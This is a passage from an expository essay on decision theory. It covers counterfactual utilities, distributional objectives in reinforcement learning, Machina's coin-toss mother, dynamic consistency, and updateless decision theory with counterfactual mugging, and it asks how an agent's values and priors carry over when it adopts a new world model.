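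$$\tilde u(d;\, y_0, \ldots, y_{K-1}) = c(y_0, \ldots, y_{K-1}) + \sum_k u_k(d;\, y_k)$$

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so estimating each term $u_k$ requires data only from patients who received treatment $k$. The term $c$ may depend on how the outcomes combine, and no trial can estimate it. But it is the same whatever the doctor does, so it cancels when the doctor compares policies.

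When there are only two actions, an additive utility recommends the same policies as some standard one. Suppose a doctor awards 10 points if the patient survives and subtracts 4 if the patient would have survived under the other treatment. With $y_d$ as the actual outcome and $y_{1-d}$ as the unrealized one,

$$10y_d - 4y_{1-d} = 14y_d - 4(y_0 + y_1)$$

The last term does not depend on the choice, so the doctor acts just like one who awards 14 points for survival and ignores everything else.

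With three or more actions, additive utilities can lead to policies that no standard utility would. In one of Koch and Imai's examples, a judge can release, supervise or detain someone before trial, and regrets detaining a person whom supervision would have kept out of trouble. The judge's comparison of detention with release then depends on what supervision would have achieved. Data on supervised people provide that information, but a standard utility leaves it out of that comparison.

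The assumption that nobody does worse with the drug than without it also solves the problem when the outcome is either survival or death. Koch and Imai show that every counterfactual utility then has an additive form, because the number of patients the drug saves equals the difference in survival with and without it. But the assumption rules out deaths caused by the drug, so a doctor who is worried about causing them can't rely on it.

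### Two models of the same drug

Identifiability matters whenever an agent replaces one world model with another. Kallus (2022) pointed out in *What's the Harm?* that if each of two versions of a website gets clicks from half of users, switching versions may affect nobody, or it may win over half of the users and lose the other half. Suppose a drug and a placebo each save half of patients. In model A, the same patients survive either way. In model B, the drug saves exactly the patients who would die on the placebo.

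| | Share of patients in model A | Share of patients in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 1/2 | 0 |
| Die either way | 1/2 | 0 |
| Survive only with the drug | 0 | 1/2 |
| Survive only without the drug | 0 | 1/2 |

Every experiment that gives each patient only one treatment produces the same data under both models. An experimenter who could copy a patient, like the observer with a duplicator described earlier, could immediately tell the models apart by giving one copy the drug and the other the placebo.

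Suppose an agent moves from model A to model B but keeps its utility function. The next table shows the average value of giving the drug under three possible utility functions.

| Utility of giving the drug | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 if the patient survives | 5 | 5 |
| The same, minus 4 if the placebo would have saved the patient | 3 | 3 |
| The same, minus 4 if the patient dies *and* the placebo would have saved them | 5 | 3 |

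The first function is standard, the second is additive, and the third is neither. If giving the placebo is worth 5 under the third function, the agent is indifferent in model A and refuses the drug in model B, although it has learned nothing new about patients.

So standard and additive utilities keep their ranking of policies when an agent switches between models that fit the same data, and other counterfactual utilities may not. But the additive function preserves only average scores. In model A, a patient who takes the drug and survives would also have survived on the placebo. The additive function gives that patient 6 and gives a patient who takes the drug and dies 0. In model B, it gives them 10 and −4. An agent that uses it to value one finished history, the task the scorers of the locked room had, therefore gets a different answer after switching models. Only the standard function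 gives each patient the same score in both models.

An agent that keeps the third function can limit the damage by collecting more detailed data. Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups. In one group, 90% survive with the drug and 10% with the placebo, and in the other the figures are reversed. By Kallus's formulas, the share of patients who would survive only without the drug is then between 40% and 50%, which rules out model A. Alternatively, the agent can judge each policy by its worst value across all the models that fit the data. The drug is then worth 3 whichever model the agent uses, though Koch and colleagues warn that such a rule can lead to overcautious choices or yield no recommendation.

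The agent can also assign probabilities to the two models. If it thinks A and B equally likely, the drug is worth 4 on average under the third function. It must then keep those probabilities when it adopts a new model, even though they don't affect any prediction about a patient who receives one treatment. If its designers replaced A with B because B was easier to compute, they would change its decisions about the drug without giving it any new evidence.

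## Scoring a whole policy instead of the history it produces

The doctor's utility functions compared what happened to one patient with what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. Unrealized branches can also affect an agent's values if the agent scores its whole policy by the range of histories that policy could produce. For example, a parent who tosses a coin to choose between two children may be glad they tossed it without minding which child wins.

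### Averages over traces and other scores

Let $P_\pi(\xi)$ be the probability that the policy $\pi$ produces the trace $\xi$. An agent with a trace-only utility function $u$ scores the policy by its average:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_\xi P_\pi(\xi)\,u(\xi)$$

This score is *linear* in the distribution of traces. If an agent follows policy $\pi_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_2$ with probability $1-\lambda$, the mixture scores $\lambda J(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)J(\pi_2)$, so it can't score higher than the better of the two policies. But an agent could instead score a policy by $F(P_\pi)$, where $F$ is some other function of the whole distribution and need not be linear.

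One such function is entropy, a standard measure of how varied a distribution is:

$$H(P_\pi) = -\sum_\xi P_\pi(\xi)\log_2 P_\pi(\xi)$$

In the free room from earlier, the resident can leave by the hall or the garden. A policy of always using the hall scores 0 bits, and so does always using the garden. Tossing a fair coin between them scores higher, at 1 bit. However, the resident leaves only once, so a record of that evening contains a single exit and shows no variety, whichever policy the resident followed.

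Entropy is also the average of $-\log_2 P_\pi(\xi)$ over the policy's traces, so one can use that quantity to score each trace, with less likely traces scoring higher. Leaving by the hall then scores 1 bit if the resident tossed a coin to choose the exit and 0 if the resident always uses the hall. If the trace records only the exit, this score is a branch-dependent utility, because the same trace scores higher when the resident might have gone into the garden.

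### Objectives that no trace utility can express

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a policy from numerical rewards. Its usual objective is an average over traces. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by the rankings of policies each one can produce.

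They proved that no trace utility can express certain rankings. One example is the aim of making a trace happen with a probability of at least 50%, without caring how far above 50% it goes. Someone who has promised a friend at least an even chance of getting a spare ticket has an aim like this. With only two possible traces, $A$ and $B$, the proof is short. If $A$ has probability $p$, the average utility is

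$$p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(B)$$

An agent that is indifferent between $p = 0.6$ and $p = 1$ must have $u(A) = u(B)$, so it is also indifferent between $p = 0.6$ and $p = 0.1$. The promise therefore has no effect on its preferences.

Subramani and colleagues connect this to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If there are finitely many complete traces, a trace utility can represent an agent's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy the theorem's four axioms, so the person with the spare ticket must violate at least one. Subramani and colleagues ask whether some reasonable objectives violate the axioms or the objectives they found are unreasonable. Their proofs can't settle this because they cover only what each kind of objective can express.

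Even a score for the whole distribution cannot distinguish some policies. If the house cannot catch fire, the policies "read until eleven, but turn the handle if there is smoke" and "read until eleven whatever happens" produce the same distribution of traces. Subramani and colleagues proved that a function defined directly on policies can still rank one above the other, while no ranking based on the distribution can. If there is a one-in-a-million chance of smoke, the distributions differ, so a score for the distribution can also rank one policy above the other.

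Some training methods already reward agents for what they might have done. In *regularised* reinforcement learning, the reward at each step depends partly on the agent's action probabilities, for example through a bonus for randomness. An agent that turns left can then score higher if it had some chance of turning right. But engineers usually add such a bonus to keep the agent exploring, so the practice is not evidence that they value randomness for its own sake.

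### One run or infinitely many

Suppose the resident stays for four evenings and wants to use both exits equally. One policy is to toss a coin every evening, and another is to alternate between the hall and the garden. Under both policies, the resident's expected share of exits by the hall is one half, so the expected shares have an entropy of 1 bit. The alternating resident gets equal shares in every actual stay. The coin-tossing resident uses the same exit all four times in one stay out of eight, and splits the exits three to one in half of all stays. The average entropy of the shares in a single stay is therefore

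$$\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.81 + \tfrac{3}{8}\cdot 1 \approx 0.78 \text{ bits}$$

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, studied this difference in general. Let $d$ be the shares of time that an agent spends in each state during one run. The two objectives are

$$\text{many runs: } F(\mathbb{E}[d]) \qquad\qquad \text{single run: } \mathbb{E}[F(d)]$$

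If $F$ is linear, the two are equal, and an agent can optimize either one. For other functions, the best policy for infinitely many runs may do badly on the one run that takes place. Researchers had still been optimizing the many-run objective for tasks such as exploration, imitation and avoiding risk. Mutti and colleagues proved an upper limit on the resulting loss that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of runs. The limit is therefore largest for a single run, as when an investor can use a trading strategy only once.

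In the simulated exploration task, the best single-run policy visited all the states equally in every run, while the best many-run policy chose at random and sometimes visited them unequally. The single-run policy needed memory, as the alternating resident does, because someone who knows only that they are in the room cannot tell which exit to take next.

Mutti and colleagues also showed that the single-run problem becomes an ordinary one if the designer treats each possible history as a separate state and gives the agent a reward of $F(d)$ at the end. This makes the single-run objective a trace-only utility function, because the reward depends only on the history that happened. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025), Santos, Sardinha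 and Melo gave the first method for single-run problems that go on indefinitely, with later steps counting for less. Their agent plans as it goes by sampling possible futures, and it outperformed the methods they compared it with.

The many-run objective does not always involve unrealized branches. If a thousand residents each toss a coin once to choose an exit, their combined record will almost certainly have an entropy close to 1 bit, and every exit in it really happened. The score depends on unrealized branches only if the policy runs too few times to produce the variety it is scored for.

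### Machina's mother

An agent that values a distribution has to decide what to do after learning which part of it came true. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gave the best-known example. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she prefers a coin toss to giving it outright to either, like the hospital that drew lots for the kidney. If $p$ is Abigail's chance of getting the treat, a simple formula that fits these preferences is

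$$V(p) = 1 + 4k\,p(1-p)$$

where $k$ is a positive number that measures how much the mother cares about sharing the chance. With $k = 1$, an outright gift is worth 1 and a fair toss is worth 2.

The coin lands in Abigail's favour. Benjamin reminds his mother that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and he asks her to toss again. If she applies the formula only to what can still happen, handing over the treat is worth 1 and another toss is worth 2, so she should agree. But she will face the same comparison after every toss, so nobody will ever eat the treat. Machina expected a real mother to tell Benjamin that he had already had his chance.

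The formula supports this answer if $p$ is Abigail's chance under the mother's whole policy. Let $x$ be Abigail's chance of ending up with the treat if she wins the first toss, and $y$ her chance if Benjamin wins it, so that $p = (x+y)/2$:

| Policy | $x$ | $y$ | $p$ | $V(p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss once | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Toss again only if Abigail wins | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1.75 |
| Toss again whoever wins | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

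Bradley and Stefánsson (2025), in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, answer that tossing again after Abigail wins would give Benjamin a three-quarters chance overall and Abigail only a quarter. As the last row shows, this assumes that the mother would not also have tossed again if Benjamin had won. So whether she should toss again after Abigail wins depends on what she would have done if Benjamin had won.

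They mention another explanation, which they consider compatible with theirs: Abigail owns the treat once she has won the toss, so Benjamin no longer has a claim to it. An ethical actualist could accept that explanation, because Abigail actually won the toss.

A trace utility never creates this kind of dependence. Its average splits into one part for the branches where Abigail wins the toss and another for those where Benjamin does:

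$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}J_{\text{Abigail wins}} + \tfrac{1}{2}J_{\text{Benjamin wins}}$$

After Abigail wins, the mother's choices can change only the first part, so she can ignore the second and still choose correctly. But multiplying out $4p(1-p)$ gives a term $-2xy$, which depends on her behaviour on both branches, so she can't find the best $x$ without knowing $y$.

### Which premise to give up

Decision theorists analyse such cases with three conditions. Bradley and Stefánsson define them roughly as follows:

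- *Consequentialism*: what an agent chooses at any moment depends only on what can still happen.
- *Reduction*: an agent ranks plans just as it would rank one-off gambles with the same results.
- *Dynamic consistency*: an agent carries out the plan that it chose at the start.

Consequentialism in this sense is different from the ethical view of the same name, which came up earlier with Stefánsson's modal consequentialism.

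Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that anyone who makes the common choices among Allais's tickets must violate at least one of the three conditions. The mother faces the same problem if she wants to toss the coin only once.

The economist Peter Hammond kept all three conditions, which means giving up the mother's preference. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), he represented decisions as trees of choices and chance events, and required agents to behave in any remaining part of a tree as they would if it were the whole tree. He also required that the tree's structure not affect the consequences of acceptable behaviour, which the philosopher Edward McClennen discusses in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Hammond derived the independence axiom from such premises. A mother who followed him would value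 the toss no more than an outright gift, and would have no reason to toss again.

Keeping both the preference for a toss and consequentialism can lead to large losses. Suppose the treat is an ice cream, and three tenths of it melts during each toss. We multiply the mother's score by the fraction left, with $k = 1$ as before.

A *myopic* mother chooses whatever looks best at each moment. She tosses the coin, which leaves 0.7 of the ice cream. Handing it over is now worth 0.7, but she thinks another toss is worth $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$, so she tosses again. That leaves 0.4, and she thinks a further toss is worth only $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, so she hands over the ice cream.

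A *sophisticated* mother treats her later choices as fixed. She foresees that she would toss twice if she started, so she gives the ice cream away at once. A *resolute* mother decides at the start on the best plan, which is to toss once, and sticks to it.

| Mother | Tosses | Ice cream left | Score of the whole policy | Condition she violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Dynamic consistency |
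| Sophisticated | 0 | 1 | 1 | Reduction |
| Resolute | 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | Consequentialism |

The sophisticated mother violates reduction because she would choose a single toss if a machine tossed the coin and handed over the ice cream, but not if she had to do both herself. A neighbour could exploit this by offering to do both jobs for a tenth of the ice cream. She would accept, since $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ is better than 1. But if she had tossed once and handed over the ice cream herself, the winner would have had 0.7 instead of 0.6, however the coin landed. McClennen's book chapter *The feasibility of resolute choice* discusses the same weakness in sophisticated choosers, who will sometimes pay an entrepreneur for something they could do better themselves.

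Machina and McClennen both reject consequentialism, which McClennen called *separability*. Machina argued that people who care about distributions treat a risk they have already faced as "consumed" rather than irrelevant. Similarly, someone choosing a dessert may take into account the dinner they have just eaten. McClennen proposed resolute choice as the alternative to separability.

### Changing the values or changing the rule

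Lotito considers Machina's and McClennen's proposals substantially equivalent. Under both, the mother hands over the ice cream after one toss, but her reasons differ. In Machina's model, she wants to hand it over because she still takes Benjamin's lost chance into account. McClennen's resolute mother may wish she could toss again, but she sticks to her plan.

Resolute choice can also help agents who don't care about unrealized branches. In Hammond's 1976 example, a person would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop. Never starting is second best, and addiction is worst. After starting, however, the person will prefer to continue. A sophisticated chooser never starts, while a resolute one starts and then stops as planned. This problem arises even when preferences concern only what actually happens, so the benefits of sticking to a plan are not evidence for branch-dependent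 values. Updateless choice also raises the question of whether a policy's benefits support such values, because its supporters defend paying for benefits on unrealized branches in counterfactual mugging.

The mother's inconsistency is a reason to reject her rule for updating. Suppose $\pi^*$ has the highest score $F(P_\pi)$ of all the policies available at the start. If the agent changes only what $\pi^*$ does from some later point on, the result is another policy that was available at the start, so it cannot score higher than $\pi^*$. This is true whether or not $F$ is linear, so an agent that keeps scoring its whole policy by the original probabilities never has a reason to abandon its plan. The myopic mother lost most of the ice cream because she recalculated $p$ after each toss and forgot the other branch.

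Trautmann and Wakker (2010) similarly concluded that, under Machina's approach, people who care whether a procedure is fair are consistent and do not need to bind themselves in advance. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues tested how people make fairness choices before and after a lottery is resolved, and found strong support for "time-consistent non-consequentialism".

A consistent preference may still be a bad one. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that people who want to share out chances will sometimes avoid information. The mother must decide which child gets heads before she learns how the coin landed, or the toss won't share the chance between them. An actualist can also accept the argument about policies and deny that Benjamin gained anything from a chance that was never realised. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if people value prospects in their own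 right, and not only for what they lead to, their behaviour over time cannot show that they are irrational. On this view, such behaviour cannot settle whether the chance was worth anything.

Not everyone who cares about a distribution should keep caring about the branches that didn't happen. Bradley and Stefánsson contrast the mother with someone who dislikes unknown odds, using a case from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on "black or green", which has a two-thirds chance of winning, to a bet on "red or green", whose chance could be anywhere from one third to 1.

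Suppose such a person then learns that the ball is not green, and may choose again between black and red. The chance of black is now between 0 and two thirds, and that of red between one third and 1. The known odds that made the first bet attractive are gone, and keeping the bet will not restore them. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore think the person should take the new information into account and may change bets. They think the mother's toss, by contrast, gave both children a benefit that lasts after the coin has landed, and that tossing again would partly destroy it. The formula for scoring a distribution does not determine which kind of case an agent is in, because that depends on why the agent valued the distribution.

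This matters when an agent adopts a new world model halfway through a plan. If a babysitter takes over after the toss, knowing the mother's formula but not that the mother has already tossed a coin, the babysitter will toss again. For her values to carry over correctly, the mother must pass on the original chances, or at least the fact that Abigail won a fair toss. The resident who wants to use both exits equally during one actual stay needs a record of the exits used so far, but not of exits they might have used instead.

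## Whether updateless choice is a matter of values or of the decision rule

The mother had to remember Benjamin's lost chance because she valued it. Someone who doesn't value lost chances can still have a reason to choose as if the coin were still in the air. An updateless agent keeps using its *prior*, the probabilities it held at the start, to weight branches that did not happen. Those weights might be part of its values or only part of its decision rule. An agent that adopts a new world model has to know which, because the new model comes with its own probabilities.

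### Preferences about a list of programs

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, treated an artificial agent as a program $S$. It receives an input $X$, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output $Y$, which is its decision. A possible world is a larger program that runs $S$ whenever the agent has to act. The agent does not know which program its world is, so it has a list of candidates $P_1, P_2, P_3, \ldots$ Running $P_i$ produces an *execution history* $E_i$, which is the trace of that world. The agent's preferences take the form of a utility for the whole list of histories:

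$$U(E_1, E_2, E_3, \ldots)$$

For each output it could return, the agent estimates how probable each list of histories would be, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this as

$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_{E} M(X, Y, E)\,U(E)$$

Here $E$ is a list of histories, and $M(X, Y, E)$ is the estimated probability of that list if the agent answers $X$ with $Y$. An ordinary agent would first remove the programs that $X$ rules out and rescale the probabilities of the rest. This agent skips that step. It may ignore programs that its choice does not affect, but only to save effort.

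Such an agent can still learn. In one of Dai's examples, it predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls, and a standard formula scores its predictions. The best policy is to state the share of red balls left in the urn. After one red ball, the agent therefore puts the chance of another at 4/9, as an agent that updates would.

A utility function over the whole list of histories can express preferences that no utility function over single histories can. Let $E_1$ be what happens if the mother's coin lands heads and $E_2$ what happens if it lands tails. To represent her preference for a toss, we assign utility only to the list, not to either history alone. The list gets 2 if different children get the treat in the two histories and 1 if the same child gets it in both.

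If the agent's preferences about each program are independent of what happens in the others, Dai noted, they reduce to a probability for each program and a utility for each history:

$$U(E_1, E_2, \ldots) = \sum_i p_i\,u_i(E_i)$$

The mother's preferences do not fit this form. Under any such sum, the two lists in which different children win would have the same total value as the two lists in which one child wins both times, but her totals are 4 and 2.

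### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced the best-known case for updateless choice in 2009, and Dai worked it out with the following figures. The agent has \$100. A predictor tosses a fair coin, and if it lands heads, asks the agent for the \$100. If it lands tails, the predictor works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and if so gives the agent \$10,000. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads. If the predictor is reliable, the two policies lead to these balances:

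| Policy | Balance on heads | Balance on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse on heads | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An agent that updates drops the tails column, compares 0 with 100 and refuses. An updateless agent compares the averages and pays.

Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is far from perfect. Suppose it predicts payment with probability $q$ if the agent would pay and $r$ if the agent would refuse. Paying then gains $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10{,}000\,(q-r)$ on average and costs $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100$, so it beats refusing whenever $q - r$ is more than 0.01.

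The table scores each history by the money in it. The tails history includes a prediction about heads, but the predictor really makes that prediction on tails, and the score doesn't count it. A trace-only utility function is therefore enough to recommend paying. A comment on *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, another of Dai's posts from 2009, suggested that preferences about different possible worlds are only approximately independent, because the worlds "can trade with each other". The mugging is a trade of this kind, and it works even if the preferences are exactly independent, because the predictor links the two histories.

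Paying doesn't violate Samuelson's axiom either, because it does worse than refusing on heads and better on tails, and the axiom does not rank such options. Like the resolute mother, the payer rejects the condition that a choice should depend only on what can still happen.

In a variant of the case, even someone who cares only about the actual result has a reason to want to be the kind of person who pays. Suppose the predictor asks for \$100 however the coin lands, and gives \$10,000 to anyone who would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who would pay either way ends up with \$10,000 however the coin lands, while someone who would never pay ends up with \$100. An ethical actualist who learns of this game before the toss should hope to choose updatelessly. Once the coin has landed, though, the actualist gains nothing by paying, because the reward depends on what they would have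 done had it landed the other way.

### Four agents

Values and decision rules can combine in four ways. Iris and Jonas value a history by its final balance. Karim adds to that a tenth of the balance he would have had if the coin had landed the other way. Lena subtracts from the final balance any amount by which she would have been richer if the coin had landed the other way, whether or not she feels regret. Only Iris and Karim update on how the coin landed.

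| Agent | Values | Rule | Score for paying | Score for refusing | Choice on heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Trace-only | Updating | 0 | 100 | Refuse |
| Jonas | Trace-only | Updateless | 5,050 | 100 | Pay |
| Karim | Branch-dependent | Updating | 1,010 | 110 | Pay |
| Lena | Branch-dependent | Updateless | 0 | 100 | Refuse |

Lena's 0 is the average of −10,100 on heads and 10,100 on tails.

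We therefore cannot tell whether someone values unrealized branches by watching them pay. If Karim counted the other side in full, his scores would be 10,100 and 200, twice Jonas's, and the two would make the same choice whatever sums the predictor offered. They would still judge finished histories differently. Suppose both have paid on heads and then learn that the predictor's safe was empty, so tails would have brought them nothing. The value of Karim's history falls from 1,010 to 10. The value of Jonas's stays at 0, although he would have refused to pay if he had known about the safe.

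The decision rule can also change while the values stay fixed, as it did in 2010 when Dai repaired a fault in the original proposal. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates the fault with an agent that chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets \$10 for pressing green twice, \$5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. Under the original rule, the agent picks the best response to one input at a time. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability $r$, red is worth $5r$ and green $10(1-r)$, so it presses red whenever $r$ is above two thirds. Under Dai's revised rule, the agent has the same payoffs and utility function but chooses the whole policy at once, so it presses green both times.

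### What the weight on tails could mean

After heads, Jonas still multiplies the tails history by one half. If that number was his degree of belief before the toss, it no longer describes what he believes. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (Wei Dai, 2009) compares several accounts of probability. On the usual account, only one possible world is real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one it is. Dai leaned towards the view that all possible worlds are real, and that a world's probability measures how much the agent cares about it. An agent that has not yet observed anything has no information to base a prior on, so any prior looks arbitrary. Dai thought this less troubling if the prior is a set of values, since people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

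If all possible worlds are real, Jonas gives up \$100 in one real world so that \$10,000 arrives in another. Every branch is then realized, so an ethical actualist could approve of his choice just by accepting that far more is actual than most people think.

Jonas could also keep the weights while believing that only the heads world is real. The sum

$$\tfrac{1}{2}u(E_{\text{heads}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(E_{\text{tails}})$$

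is then no longer an expectation about anything. It gives value to a history that never happened, so these values, like those of Bob's supporter in the kidney case, are separable but not actualist. So the same formula is compatible with ethical actualism if the weights are beliefs that Jonas held before the toss, and incompatible with it if they measure a concern for tails that outlasts the toss.

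Even this kind of concern would not lead a scorer to give the locked evening a 6. Suppose the resident who might have become restless turns out to be contented. A scorer who still cares about the restless branch in proportion to its prior probability gives the finished evenings 9.7 and 9.2, the same scores as at noon. The 0.5 difference comes entirely from how a restless resident would have fared, whereas the locked evening got a 6 because the resident had no way out.

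Treating the prior as a measure of how much one cares about each world invites wishful thinking. One commenter on Dai's post asked why anyone should not simply care about the worlds in which everything turns out well. Dai replied that people care about other worlds and want to make those better too. He argued that if you would not put all your money into lottery tickets after seeing proof that all possible worlds are real, you already care more about worlds that follow simple laws. This plausibly describes what people care about, but it does not show that someone who bought the tickets would be making a mistake. David Matolcsi, in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, imagines being told that there is a 50% chance of Bigfoot standing in the next room. If probabilities only measured caring, the speaker would only be expressing how much they care about worlds where Bigfoot is there, but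 Matolcsi does not think one can dismiss the statement like a taste for vanilla ice cream.

An agent's choices alone rarely show which parts of its reasoning are beliefs and which are values. Matolcsi points out that a person's willingness to bet on hyperinflation depends both on how likely they think it is and on how little the winnings would buy if it happened. In the mugging, an agent that gives heads a probability of one half and values every dollar equally behaves just like an agent that gives heads a probability of three quarters and values a dollar on heads a third as much as a dollar on tails. Someone translating an agent's values into a new model cannot tell from its past choices alone which of the two it is.

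### Keeping a commitment

*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* explains paying without assuming that the payer cares about other worlds. It describes paying as something like "cooperating with your past self", which it treats as separate from decision theory. On this view, Jonas would rather keep his \$100 once the coin has landed, but he pays because he would have agreed to before the toss.

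Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (updateless decision theory), examined how far this explanation applies. An agent with an ordinary updating rule can see that it will face situations like the mugging and will do better on average if it commits now. It can't list every such situation in advance, so it makes one general commitment to act as it would have wanted to commit. Its values do not change. But the commitment gives it a reason to pay only if it made the commitment before the predictor turned up. An agent that came into existence with the coin already showing heads would have no earlier commitment to keep.

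The timing of the prediction also matters. Suppose the predictor made its prediction before the agent committed itself. An agent that chose its commitment by *causal decision theory* refuses to pay, because it counts only the effects of its acts, and a later commitment cannot affect an earlier prediction. An agent that chose its commitment by *evidential decision theory* also counts what its acts indicate. Its commitment is evidence about what the predictor foresaw, so it can still have reason to pay.

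Caring about other worlds covers some cases that commitment misses. An agent that begins to exist after the coin lands heads can pay for the sake of a counterpart that begins to exist after it lands tails, if it thinks such a counterpart exists. Stastny notes that this does not work for a strict follower of causal decision theory, since paying on heads causes nothing on tails. The same restriction applies to Karim, who pays only because he treats his choice on heads as evidence of what would have happened on tails.

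Stastny also considered that the agent being asked for money may be a simulation the predictor is running to predict the real agent. Paying would then earn the real agent \$10,000. This motive requires neither a commitment nor any interest in unrealized branches, so Iris could act on it with her trace-only values and her updating rule. Stastny doubts that the argument is dependable. A simplified simulation might not choose as the full agent would. A predictor could also simulate an agent that reasons the same way but wants staplers where the original wants paperclips, and neither would then have a reason to benefit the other.

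Stastny found that rejecting every rival theory can also lead someone to updateless choice, and thought this route is persuasive mostly because it is hard to reason about which of several copies one might be. That argument is about the decision rule. Of these motives, only concern for worlds the agent believes to be unreal means that the agent pays because its values depend on branches that never happen.

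### Whether the old prior must survive

The motives lead to different choices when a new world model excludes a world that the old one allowed. Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of π in place of the coin, asking for \$100 if the digit is even and rewarding payers if it is odd. The agent's old model gave each possibility even odds. Then the agent calculates the digit and finds that it is even, so the odd world was never possible. The agent still values dollars as before, so its utility function carries over to the new model. Under the new model's probabilities, paying is worth \$0 and refusing is worth \$100, so the agent refuses. Under the old prior, paying is worth \$5,050 and refusing is worth \$100, so it pays.

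If the agent keeps weight $w$ on the odd world, paying is worth $10{,}100\,w$ and refusing is worth 100, so it pays whenever $w$ is above 1/101. A translator who carried over the utility function perfectly but rounded weights below 2% to zero could therefore reverse the decision.

| Why the agent pays | What its weight on the excluded world is | What must survive the shift |
|---|---|---|
| It cares about every possible world | Part of its values | The utility function and the prior |
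| It is keeping a commitment | The probability it held when it committed itself | The utility function, and a record of the commitment and the probabilities behind it |
| It may be inside the prediction | A belief | The utility function alone |

The case for carrying the whole prior across is weakest where the excluded world is logically impossible. Stastny thinks it makes no sense to care about such worlds for their own sake. An agent can still care about possible worlds where the predictor happened to bet on the opposite parity and the outcome depends on the same choice, but it is then giving weight to those worlds, not to the impossible one. The commitment motive does extend to mathematical facts, as long as the agent committed before it knew them.

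A weight is also useless without a history to attach it to. Someone who cares about the physical universe must restate those preferences as preferences about how a program runs. Dai listed doing this faithfully as a major open problem and offered no general method. An agent that keeps its old prior must do it for the world it now believes in and for every excluded world that retains some weight, including worlds built from objects that its new model cannot describe.

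Dai suggested giving the agent preferences over all mathematical structures from the start, so that no later discovery could fall outside them. A narrower set can fail. Matolcsi recalls a question Dai once posed about trustworthy aliens who say they own a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this in general, so a prior that covers only worlds a computer could run gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero, and no evidence could raise it.

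### When an agent can safely drop a branch

For most decisions the agent loses nothing by forgetting excluded worlds. Demski and colleagues split the expected utility of a choice $\phi$ across the observations $o$ that the agent might have made:

$$E_p(u \mid \phi) = \sum_o p(o \mid \phi)\,E_p(u \mid \phi, o)$$

If $\phi$ has almost no effect on the probabilities or on how things go after other observations, only the term for the actual observation matters to the decision. The updateless agent then chooses as an updating one would. For example, buying an umbrella after a forecast of rain doesn't affect the agent's counterpart who heard a forecast of sun.

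When a predictor links the branches, the answer depends on what the predictor takes into account. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent that would pay \$10 on heads earns \$100 on tails. The coin is biased, every degree of bias is equally likely at first, and the agent watches some practice tosses. In one version, the predictor predicts what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw. The agent should then estimate the bias from those tosses and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. Ten heads in a row raise the chance to 11/12, so it should refuse. In the other version, the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, and the agent should pay no matter which tosses it saw.

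The same reasoning suggests how to treat an old prior. If everyone who predicts the agent also reasons from the new model, the agent loses little by adopting that model's probabilities. But if some predictors still reason from what the agent might have believed, the agent can lose money by forgetting those possibilities. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat what it learns by calculation the same way, but they have not yet found out how, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent just thinks for longer.

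### The cost of keeping a bad prior

An agent that expects muggings about digits of π does best if its choices in them ignore the digits. But the same mathematics may help it build bridges or break codes, and an agent that never uses what it works out will do badly at both. Acting on a fact therefore lets the agent benefit from the information, but stops it coordinating with the counterparts it would have had if the fact had been different. The agent can't avoid this tradeoff by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, since that decision would depend on the facts.

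Defenders of updateless choice can reply that the agent may learn anything, as long as it responds to what it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. This works if the earlier self had sensible opinions. Demski and colleagues point out that the early beliefs of an agent with limited computing power can be almost anything, because it has not had time to think. They also proved that, if only outward behaviour affects results, an agent that chooses its whole policy using a fixed prior never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself. This shows that the agent is stable, but not that its prior is good, because the agent uses that prior to judge the alternatives.

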